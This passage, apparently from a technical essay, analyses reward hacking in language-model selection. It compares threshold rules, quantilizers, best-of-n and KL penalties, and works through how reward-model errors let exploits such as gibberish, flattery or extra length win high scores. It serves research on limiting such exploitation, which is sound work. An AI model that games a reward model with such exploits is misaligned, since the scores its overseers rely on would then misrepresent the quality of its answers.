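Accepting every output above a threshold can spread exploitation if developers then remove duplicates. Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times, and 920 of the answers reach the threshold. Of these, 900 are the same correct sentence, and the other 20 are exploits, each worded differently. Picking one of the 920 at random gives an exploit about 2% of the time. If the developers first delete repeated answers, only 21 remain, and the exploit share rises to 95%. Removing duplicates raises the exploit share whenever good answers repeat more often than exploits do.

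Training can also push a model toward equal probabilities. Developers sometimes add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so that the model keeps trying different outputs. If all acceptable outputs earn the same reward, a bonus for entropy over whole outputs favors making them equally probable, as the uniform rule does. However, developers usually apply the bonus to each token. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a mathematics model with such a bonus. At a strength of 0.005, the model's choice of first token became nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its solutions turned into largely meaningless text. Neither problem occurred at 0.001.

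In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens so easily. A language model may choose from 150,000 tokens, few of which make sense at any given point, so a tiny increase in the probability of each bad token can add up to a substantial total. If the total probability of bad tokens is ε at every step, the chance of writing T tokens without a bad one is (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.1%, this is about 60% for 512 tokens but less than 2% for 4,096. In one experiment, on arithmetic puzzles with a 512-token limit, the strongest bonus cut the model's accuracy from 64% to about zero.

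The nonsense in these two studies earned no reward, so it was not an exploit. The results show only that pressure toward equal probabilities can make a model produce nonsense even when the reward discourages it. A reward model that accepted some of the nonsense would discourage it less.

The reply is also weak against exploits that language models already write often. Extra length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases are not rare in ordinary output, and Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list them among the features that models exploit to raise their scores.

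## Equal probability for every output, or probability weighted by a reference distribution

A system that samples answers from a language model and accepts the first one that scores above the threshold follows the reference-weighted rule, even if its designers consider all acceptable answers equally good. Its exploit share therefore depends on the reference distribution π much more than on the number of high-scoring strings.

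### Search favors common outputs

Let q be the probability that a single draw from π reaches the threshold, written π(A) in the earlier table. (In the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, q was a number of corrupt states.) For any output y that reaches the threshold, the search returns y on the first draw with probability π(y), on the second with probability (1 − q)π(y), because the first draw must fail, on the third with probability (1 − q)²π(y), and so on. These probabilities sum to π(y)/q, the reference-weighted probability. The search takes 1/q draws on average.

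Giving every acceptable output the same probability takes more draws, because the system has to discard most appearances of the common ones. If m is the probability of the rarest acceptable output, the system can keep each acceptable y with probability m/π(y). Each acceptable output then has probability m of being drawn and kept, so the search takes 1/(m|A|) draws on average. Suppose there are two acceptable outputs, with probabilities of 49% and 2% under π. An ordinary search takes about two draws, while giving the two outputs equal probability takes 25, because the system discards 96% of the common output's appearances.

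### A good score every time, or only on average

The usual justification for the uniform rule is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that spreads probability most evenly among those that meet the stated requirements. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P(y) log P(y). If every output must reach τ, only members of A can have nonzero probability, and entropy is highest when each has probability 1/|A|.

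The answer is very different if the requirement is slightly weaker, so that choices only have to be good enough on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this weaker requirement to model people who give feedback to robots as satisficers. The maximum-entropy solution is then a Boltzmann distribution, in which P(y) is proportional to exp(βr(y)). In the derivation, β is the multiplier on the average requirement and η is the multiplier on the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to P(y) to zero gives −log P(y) − 1 + βr(y) + η = 0, and solving for P(y) gives the exponential.

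The Boltzmann distribution protects poorly against exploits, although it is a reasonable model of people who choose well but imperfectly. Under the uniform rule, scoring further above the threshold doesn't make an exploit more likely. Under the Boltzmann distribution with a positive β, each extra point multiplies an output's probability by e^β, so the highest-scoring exploits gain the most. Outputs below the threshold also remain possible, because other outputs' higher scores can make up for them.

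Both solutions ignore π, but each has a counterpart that stays as close to π as possible, measured by KL divergence. If every output must be acceptable, the counterpart is the reference-weighted rule. For any P that uses only acceptable outputs, the divergence from π equals log(1/q) plus the divergence of P from that rule, so it is smallest when the two are equal. If only the average reward has to reach τ, the counterpart multiplies each π(y) by exp(βr(y)) and rescales. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same form as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, where β = 1/λ.

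| | Every output must reach τ | Only the average must reach τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spread probability as evenly as possible | 1/\|A\| for each acceptable output (uniform rule) | Proportional to exp(βr(y)) |
| Stay as close to π as possible | π(y)/q for each acceptable output (reference-weighted rule) | Proportional to π(y)exp(βr(y)) |

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a way to make satisficing precise. It ranks outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution π. At q = 1 it imitates π, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the outputs that π can produce. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. In one of its examples, an AI system tasked with curing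 cancer could lower cancer rates by making people die of another disease first, but people would hardly ever attempt this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it.

Apart from ties at the cutoff, a quantilizer differs from the reference-weighted rule only in fixing q, the accepted share of the reference distribution π, and letting the reward threshold τ vary by prompt, instead of the reverse. Fixing q is useful because reward-model scores are not comparable across prompts, and a quantilizer uses only the ranking within each prompt. The disadvantage is that it always returns an output, even if π produces nothing good for that prompt. If π gives every output the same probability, the quantilizer reduces to the uniform rule.

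Its guarantee follows from one property. An accepted output has a probability of at most π(y)/q, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π. Now suppose each output has a hidden cost c(y) ≥ 0, the amount by which the proxy reward overstates its true reward, and let k be the average of this cost under π. The quantilizer's average cost is

Σ P(y)c(y) ≤ Σ (π(y)/q)c(y) = k/q.

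Sampling from the top 10% of π can therefore raise the average hidden cost at most 10-fold, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100-fold, even if nobody knows which outputs carry the cost.

If c(y) is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, the same bound limits the exploit share to at most π(E)/q. If one output in 10,000 is an exploit under π, a quantilizer with q = 1% produces an exploit at most 1% of the time. If one output in 100 is an exploit, the bound is 100%, so it provides no useful limit.

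### Why a cap on the ratio leads to a cutoff

A quantilizer multiplies the probability under π of every output it accepts by 1/q, even though some of these outputs have higher scores than others. This is the best policy for designers who know only that the average hidden cost under π is k.

Suppose the designers want to guarantee that the system's average cost is at most k/q. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on a single output y, whose cost is then k/π(y). The system's average cost is then k × P(y)/π(y), so P(y)/π(y) must not exceed 1/q for any output. This limits each output's probability to π(y)/q. To get the highest average proxy reward, the designers should give the highest-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next highest, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the outputs used have a combined probability of q under π, and the result is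 exactly the quantilizer. Any other distribution within the limits gives a higher-scoring output less than its maximum probability and gives the difference to a lower-scoring one.

Best-of-n has a similar cap, because it can return y only if y is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most nπ(y). Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 10% therefore give the same worst-case protection. If there are no ties, the quantilizer always returns an output from the top 10% of π by reward, while best-of-10 does so about 65% of the time, since the chance that all ten draws fall below the top 10% is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

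### How the cap differs from a KL penalty

However, best-of-10 stays closer to π in KL divergence than the quantilizer does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the known bound for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. The quantilizer's divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The two measures give different results because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new distribution, while the cap depends only on the largest ratio.

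KL divergence can be small even when one output becomes far more likely. Suppose training raises the probability of one output from one in ten billion to one in a hundred and reduces all the others by about 1%. That output is now 100 million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.17 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a divergence of 4.6 nats, yet makes no output more than 100 times as likely. If the output that training made more likely were disastrous, a designer who looked only at KL divergence would choose the wrong system.

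A KL penalty also continues to reward higher scores. The gibberish that fooled a leading reward model averaged 43.8 points, and GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. With λ = 1, the optimum under a KL penalty would multiply the odds of an output scoring 43.8 relative to one scoring 17.5 by e^26.3, or about 260 billion. The reference-weighted rule leaves those odds unchanged if both outputs reach the threshold. Some gibberish is so improbable under π that even a factor of 260 billion makes no practical difference, but the factor grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

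*Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that some researchers have argued KL penalties are too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably. One alternative averages the ratio P(y)/π(y) without taking its logarithm. In the example above, that average is about a million for the trained system and 100 for the quantilizer, so it ranks them correctly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this average ratio matters when selecting answers with an imperfect reward model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on outputs from π. They prove that, for any selection method and any C from 16 up to the largest possible ratio, there is a case in which some policy with an average ratio of at most C outperforms the method by at least ¼ε√C. They propose a method that penalizes high ratios. Its multiplier rises linearly with the score, so it favors high scores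 more than a quantilizer does but much less than a KL penalty can. On grade-school math problems, best-of-n became less accurate once n was too large, although its proxy reward kept rising. The new method's accuracy did not fall as n grew. These experiments support limiting the ratio, but they did not test a flat threshold.

A quantilizer's average ratio is 1/q, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also guarantees that the average size of the reward model's error on the chosen outputs is at most ε/√q. If the root-mean-square error under π is at most ε = 0.05 and q = 4%, the error on the chosen outputs averages at most 0.25. If we knew only that the average error under π was at most 0.05, the limit would be 1.25.

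### An example with three outputs

Gans gives a small example in which these rules differ sharply. A model can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability, the probability that the user finds each one acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the rare third output. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the third output scores highest even though it is the least acceptable.

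Gans uses the example to compare the original model with one that maximizes the proxy. The table applies the other rules to the same numbers, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Rule | Good output | Mediocre output | Exploit | Largest ratio to π | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 49% | 49% | 2% | 1 | 0.74 |
| Maximize | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0.40 |
| Boltzmann, average proxy 0.6 | 38% | 20% | 42% | 21 | 0.63 |
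| Uniform | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25 | 0.65 |
| Reference-weighted | 96% | 0% | 4% | 2 | 0.88 |

The uniform rule is better than maximizing but worse than not selecting at all. It helps by removing the mediocre output, but it also raises the exploit's probability from 2% to 50%. The reference-weighted rule also removes the mediocre output, but it raises the exploit's probability only to 4%.

A well-chosen KL penalty does nearly as well here. With λ at about 0.035, its optimum has an average acceptability of 0.86, and it falls below the original model's 0.74 only when λ is less than about 0.008. The threshold therefore has only a small advantage in this example if the designers can tune λ against the true reward, but a larger one if they can't, because lowering λ always raises the proxy reward, even though acceptability eventually drops to 0.40.

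### When the proxy also underrates outputs

The guarantee so far concerns outputs that the proxy overrates. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asks what happens when the proxy can also underrate outputs. Carey splits true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden reward, which is negative for exploits and positive for outputs that the proxy underrates. The reference distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the designers know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over them.

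If no output has a hidden reward above c, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee. The extra term appears because hidden gains can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations have a hidden reward of +1 and the other 10% have −9. The average is zero, so k = 0 and the demonstrations look harmless. But if the bad 10% have the highest proxy rewards, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks only those and loses 9 every time, exactly the loss the formula gives.

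Carey proves that a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee if the hidden reward has no upper or lower limit. Only pure imitation is safe in that case, because any change in the probabilities might favor an output with a huge hidden loss over one with a huge hidden gain. If losses have a limit but gains do not, the best guarantee always comes from either pure maximizing or pure imitation.

These failures depend on designers knowing only the net average. If they can limit the average overestimate without subtracting underestimates, the k/q bound holds however large the hidden gains are. With a reward model, they could estimate that average by having people grade a sample of outputs from π and averaging only the cases in which the score was too high. But a sample can easily miss rare outputs that the model greatly overrates, and these could account for most of k.

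### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. In each one, the proxy reward was deliberately flawed.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
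| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. A reinforcement learning agent served as the maximizer, and a network trained on all the demonstrations served as the imitator.

The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three environments. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey therefore overstates the results by reporting in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

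The theory did not predict where quantilization would work, either. Only Video Pinball had a guarantee, because it is the only one of the three environments in which the hidden reward has an upper limit, but the clear success came in Hopper. Selecting for forward lean there also selected better hopping because the two were correlated in the human demonstrations, and the guarantee doesn't take that correlation into account.

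Small samples may explain some of the disappointing results. A fraction of 0.01 leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and few networks could learn pinball well from four games. The paper's text gives the range of tested fractions as 0.125 to 0.5, but its plots show results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The experiments show that a quantilizer can avoid failures that ruin a maximizer, but it was clearly worth using instead of imitation in only one case. None of the experiments involved a language model or a learned reward model.

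### Exploits in the reference distribution

The guarantee is relative to π, so it is only as good as π. Suppose we exchange two probabilities in Gans's example, so that the exploit has a probability of 49% and the good output 2%, as might happen with flattery. The reference-weighted rule then produces the exploit 96% of the time, and its average acceptability is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the reference distribution. The uniform rule still gives 0.65. Weighting by π protects against exploits that are rarer than good answers, but it makes common exploits worse.

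Wahi also argues that an exploit may lie close to the original model's behavior, so a small shift in probability can be enough to favor it. No limit on how far a system moves from π, whether a cap on the ratio or a KL penalty, can rule this out.

One response is to choose π more carefully. Taylor suggested imitating humans, and a language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on an AI safety forum, discusses prompting such a model to describe what a good person would do to accomplish a task. But the model might imitate someone who only thinks of themselves as good, since that text would fit the prompt just as well. A commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the reference distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering, not to make language models safer. This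 is a fair defense of the theorem, but developers still have to find a safe reference, which is harder if the reference changes between training rounds.

### What happens as q shrinks

The essay's main objection is that a quantilizer becomes more powerful only by becoming less safe. If π produces a brilliant solution once in a million draws, the system needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably. The guarantee then allows the average hidden harm to grow a million-fold. The search also takes about a million draws, so the computation required grows as fast as the permitted harm.

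*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of AI agents, adds that designers may not notice when they have lowered q too far, because lowering it seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In Gans's example, lowering q from 1 to 0.51 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.88, but lowering it further reduces acceptability to 0.80 at q = 0.1 and 0.40 at q = 0.02. The average proxy reward rises at every step. A fixed threshold can fail more abruptly. Moving τ from 0.62 to 0.63 excludes the good output, and acceptability falls from 0.88 to 0.40.

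Designers can avoid part of this problem by improving π instead of lowering q. If further training on good demonstrations made the brilliant solution appear once in a hundred draws, a q of 1% would be enough, though designers would have to check that the training had not also made exploits more common. For everyday tasks that a model already does well much of the time, q need not be small, so the objection matters most for tasks at the limit of what the model can do.

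Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a system applies a quantilizer with q = 0.5 to every token it writes. Each token becomes at most twice as likely, but a whole answer of 100 tokens can become 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely. If the hidden harm is the sum of harms from independent choices, its average still at most doubles. It can grow far more if harm depends on the combination, as when individually harmless lines of code form a harmful program. Developers should therefore apply the quantilizer to complete answers, or to whole plans if an agent takes many steps. But whole plans are harder to rank, and the best ones may have very little probability under π.

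### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

Another objection is that a quantilizer achieves about the same proxy reward as a maximizer that can only choose among strategies with short descriptions, of roughly log₂(1/q) bits. In a fixed numbered list of random draws from π, the first draw in the top fraction q will usually appear around position 1/q, and writing down that position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer with that many bits can therefore point to an output at least as good as a typical choice by the quantilizer. The reverse also holds if π favors short descriptions strongly enough, because π then gives the best n-bit strategy a probability of around 2^(−n). On this view, q = 1% amounts to less than seven bits of optimization and q = one in a million to about 20, so if a maximizer with 20 bits is dangerous, a quantilizer with q = one in a million is too.

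The comparison is correct about the proxy reward but leaves out harm that the proxy doesn't measure. The limited maximizer always chooses the same strategy, which could be an exploit, whereas the quantilizer chooses at random and makes no exploit more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. The reverse comparison also needs a reference distribution that favors strategies with short descriptions. A distribution of human behavior need not do this, since a harmful plan can be easy to describe even if people almost never attempt it.

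The same consideration applies to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since maximizing is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under π. More exactly, it would delegate at most 1/q times as often as π does. This reply doesn't fully answer the problem, raised in *Embedded Agency*, that a quantilizer improving itself or building another agent has no special reason to make the new one a quantilizer. If people often build ordinary maximizers, a system that imitates them will too, and the cap on the ratio offers little protection.

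## Where reward-model errors lie and how high to set the threshold

The k/q guarantee holds wherever the reward model's errors lie, so it doesn't help designers choose between accepting the top half of the reference distribution and accepting the top hundredth. That choice depends on how true reward changes as proxy reward rises. If true reward keeps rising too, a higher threshold is always better, but if the highest-scoring outputs are mostly exploits, a very high threshold will accept mostly exploits.

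### Finding the best threshold

Rank the outputs of π by proxy reward and give each one a quantile u between 0 and 1, so that an output at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what π produces. Let m(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u. With a threshold at quantile t, the reference-weighted rule accepts a share 1 − t of π. If there are no ties, its average true reward is the average of m above t:

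f(t) = (1/(1 − t)) ∫ₜ¹ m(u) du.

Differentiating gives

f′(t) = (f(t) − m(t))/(1 − t).

Raising the threshold therefore helps only while the outputs at the threshold are worse than the average output above it. Once they are better, raising it further lowers the average quality of the accepted outputs.

Suppose true reward equals the quantile up to 0.95, and the top 5% of outputs are worthless exploits. Then m(u) = u below 0.95 and 0 above it, and f(t) = (0.9025 − t²)/(2(1 − t)) for thresholds up to 0.95. Setting f(t) = m(t) = t gives t² − 2t + 0.9025 = 0, so the best threshold is 1 − √0.0975, or about 0.69.

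| Threshold quantile | Average proxy quantile | Average true reward | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Maximize | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

At the best threshold, exploits are about three times as common as in the reference distribution and about a sixth as common as under maximizing. The threshold is still worth using here because the improvement in sound answers outweighs the harm from the extra exploits. A designer who cared only about keeping exploits rare would sample from the reference distribution without selecting.

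The best threshold is also far below 0.95, where the exploits begin. A minimum score can't exclude outputs that score above it, so the threshold has to be low enough to dilute the exploits with sound answers. Whenever m rises to a single peak and then falls, the best threshold is below the peak, because beyond the peak everything above the threshold is worse than the outputs at it.

Setting the threshold too high loses much more true reward than setting it too low by a similar amount. A threshold of 0.5 is 0.19 too low and loses about 0.04 of true reward, while a threshold of 0.9 is 0.21 too high and loses about 0.23. Designers who are unsure where the exploits begin should err on the low side.

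If the worthless share at the top is c instead of 5%, the best threshold is 1 − √(2c − c²), and the exploit share there is √(c/(2 − c)). With c = 1%, the best threshold is 0.86 and the exploit share is 7%. With c = 20%, they are 0.40 and 33%. The best threshold that Everitt and colleagues derived for the uniform rule, 1 − √x, has a similar form because it balances the same two effects.

The results change if the same exploits lie elsewhere on the scale. If they are spread evenly over all quantiles, the exploit share is 5% at every threshold, and higher thresholds are always better. If they lie between the 70th and 75th percentiles, a threshold at the 70th spreads exploitation, because 17% of accepted outputs are exploits while a maximizer never produces one.

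### Comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n returns an output at quantile u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. In the example with worthless outputs in the top 5%, its average true reward is 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1). This is highest at n = 4, where the true reward is 0.62 and the exploit share is 18.5%. Accepting the top quarter of π gives a true reward of 0.68 and an exploit share of 20%. Both methods make any output at most 4 times as likely as it is under π. The threshold accepts slightly more exploits, but its sound answers have an average true reward of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for best-of-4.

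The best threshold is never worse than best-of-n, whatever the shape of m. For n = 4, suppose a system draws a random threshold t with density 12t²(1 − t), then picks an output from π above that threshold. The resulting density at u is ∫₀ᵘ 12t² dt = 4u³, the same as for best-of-4. The true reward of best-of-4 is therefore an average of f(t) over many thresholds, so it can't exceed the highest value of f.

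The same argument works for any rule whose density never falls as the proxy reward rises, including the optimum under a KL penalty, because every such rule is a mixture of threshold rules. In the example, a KL penalty applied to the quantile achieves a true reward of at most about 0.59.

This result applies to one prompt and assumes that designers can find the best threshold. It considers only true reward, so another rule may achieve the same reward with a smaller KL divergence. If m rises all the way to the top, the best threshold is at the top, where the threshold rule is the same as maximizing.

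### Measured over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and then falls as optimization increases. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gains in gold reward fitted these formulas:

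- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000.

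Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

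They did not test a threshold, but we can infer something about m from the best-of-n curves. If m never fell as u rose, a larger n could never hurt. Since the gold score did eventually fall, m must fall somewhere, and the drop at large n suggests that it falls near the top of u's range. A moderate threshold helps when m has this shape.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem about how average true reward changes with optimization strength. It covers best-of-n and similar methods in which one setting controls that strength. They conclude that as the setting increases, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The turning point may be a peak, as in over-optimization, or a low point after which more optimization helps.

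The theorem is too broad because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 30th and 60th percentiles and above the 95th, and 0 elsewhere. Expected true reward under best-of-n is then 0.6ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises, falls and rises again: it is 0.35 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 2, 0.30 at n = 5 and 0.41 at n = 10. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the setting. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if m has a single peak.

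Even a corrected version of the theorem would not cover a hard threshold. The theorem requires that a stronger setting always raise the probability of higher-scoring outputs relative to lower-scoring ones. Under a threshold t, the density is flat above t, so raising t removes some outputs without changing the relative odds of any two that remain. The theorem also requires every setting to allow the same outputs, but a higher threshold allows fewer.

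The formula for f′(t) shows that if m rises to a single peak and then falls, f can change direction only once, from rising to falling. If m has two peaks, f can change direction more than once, as best-of-n can. In the counterexample to the theorem, f rises from 0.35 with no selection to 0.50 at the 30th percentile, falls to 0.125 at the 60th, and then rises to 1 at the 95th. A designer who raised the threshold until results got worse would stop at about the 30th percentile, where f is 0.50.

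### Tuning with graded samples

Khalaf and colleagues also propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the turning point. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, where the true rewards might come from a larger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy rewards to quantiles and looks for the setting at which the derivative of average true reward is zero. For best-of-n, this means solving

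∫₀¹ m(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the example with worthless outputs in the top 5%, the solution is n ≈ 3.9, which rounds to 4.

Setting a threshold is simpler. Designers can sort the graded sample by proxy reward, average the true rewards from the top down, and put the threshold where this running average is highest. This is harder at the top of the scale, where there are few data. A sample of 1,000 outputs has only ten in the top 1%, and it will probably contain no exploits if they occur once in 10,000 draws. Missing them matters little if the threshold is moderate. If they all reach a threshold that accepts 10% of draws from π, they make up only 0.1% of the acceptable set, but they would make up half of it if the threshold accepted only 0.02% of draws.

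The paper's experiments used soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(s × proxy reward). At s = 0, it picks at random from the n outputs, which is the same as sampling from π, and as s grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. A moderate s hedges against errors among the highest-scoring outputs. However, higher scores still get more weight, so the mixture argument applies and the best threshold would do at least as well on any one prompt.

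In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only 5% of the summaries, soft best-of-n with the best value of s had a 10% higher expected reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In a second test, they trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong. They then used each proxy to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimization occurred, tuning n or s avoided the decline. If a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, the best setting was s = 0, which means no selection, and no threshold would have helped either.

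*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with up to 256 answers per prompt. A language model judged how harmless each chosen answer was. With the weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. But harmlessness scores stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 at every setting, so there was little to gain from tuning. With the strong reward model, scores rose to around 0.8.

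Their theory also explains why softening can help. With unlimited samples, their upper bound on the true reward lost by best-of-n grows with the reward model's largest error on any output, however rare that output is. For soft best-of-n, the bound depends instead on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, but it also gains a term that shrinks as s grows. A moderate s can therefore give a better guarantee when a few errors are much larger than the rest.

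### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether m keeps rising at the top depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and suppose that V and X are independent. In the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa examine what happens to the average of V if we accept only outputs with U ≥ t and then raise t, where t is a score, not a quantile. The later paper by Kwa and colleagues notes that this could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. Such a satisficer follows the reference-weighted rule.

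If true reward V and error X both have a standard normal distribution, half of every extra point of proxy reward is real, on average. This follows from a formula in the paper by Gao and colleagues, which gives the real share as Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). The average V is 1.24 when accepting the top 10% of outputs, 1.88 for the top 1%, and 2.38 for the top 0.1%. In this case, raising the threshold always increases average true reward, though more slowly than it increases the proxy.

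The normal distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of values above four standard deviations are also above five. A very high U therefore most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high X, rather than an extreme value of either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit and the tail of X is lighter than any exponential, the average of V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

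With heavy tails, the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential. A very high score is then more likely to come from one enormous error than from a combination of two moderately high values. By a theorem in the paper, if the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average of V returns to its value under π as the threshold rises, because all the extra selection goes into finding larger errors.

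Nearly the same effect occurs in a simple example. Let V be standard normal, and let the reward model be exactly right except that it adds 100 points to one in every 1,000 outputs, chosen at random.

| Threshold score | Share of accepted outputs with the error | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 2.44 | 12% | 2.44 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

The best threshold is 2.44, where outputs at the threshold are exactly as good as the average accepted output. At a threshold of 4, nearly every accepted output is an error, because sound outputs that good are much rarer than one in 1,000.

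Adding a million points instead of 100 would give the same table. A KL penalty doesn't provide this protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true reward. A moderate, fixed threshold therefore protects better than a KL penalty against a few enormous errors, but it fails in much the same way if designers keep raising it.

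A reader of the essay objected that returning to the average of π is hardly "catastrophic", since optimization started there. The authors replied that they meant the word as in "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses a skill completely, and that a trained model no better aligned than the original would still be a bad outcome. Under independence, the result can't be worse than the average of π. It can be much worse if the largest errors occur on the worst outputs, as in the example with worthless outputs in the top 5%, where the average falls from 0.45 to 0.

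The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that the reward model's error is independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues show this with an error that has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward, V, which follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so raising the threshold can't make the average V of accepted outputs grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because an output at V = 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than one at V = 0. The average is still bounded, as they argue. Making the reward model perfectly accurate on the best outputs made selection worse, because those outputs no longer received the large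 positive errors that mediocre outputs did.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of an ordinary chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that real reward models have light-tailed errors, although such a sample would miss very rare exploits. But light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward would not cause the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent, because outputs with very large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

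### Do errors concentrate among the best outputs?

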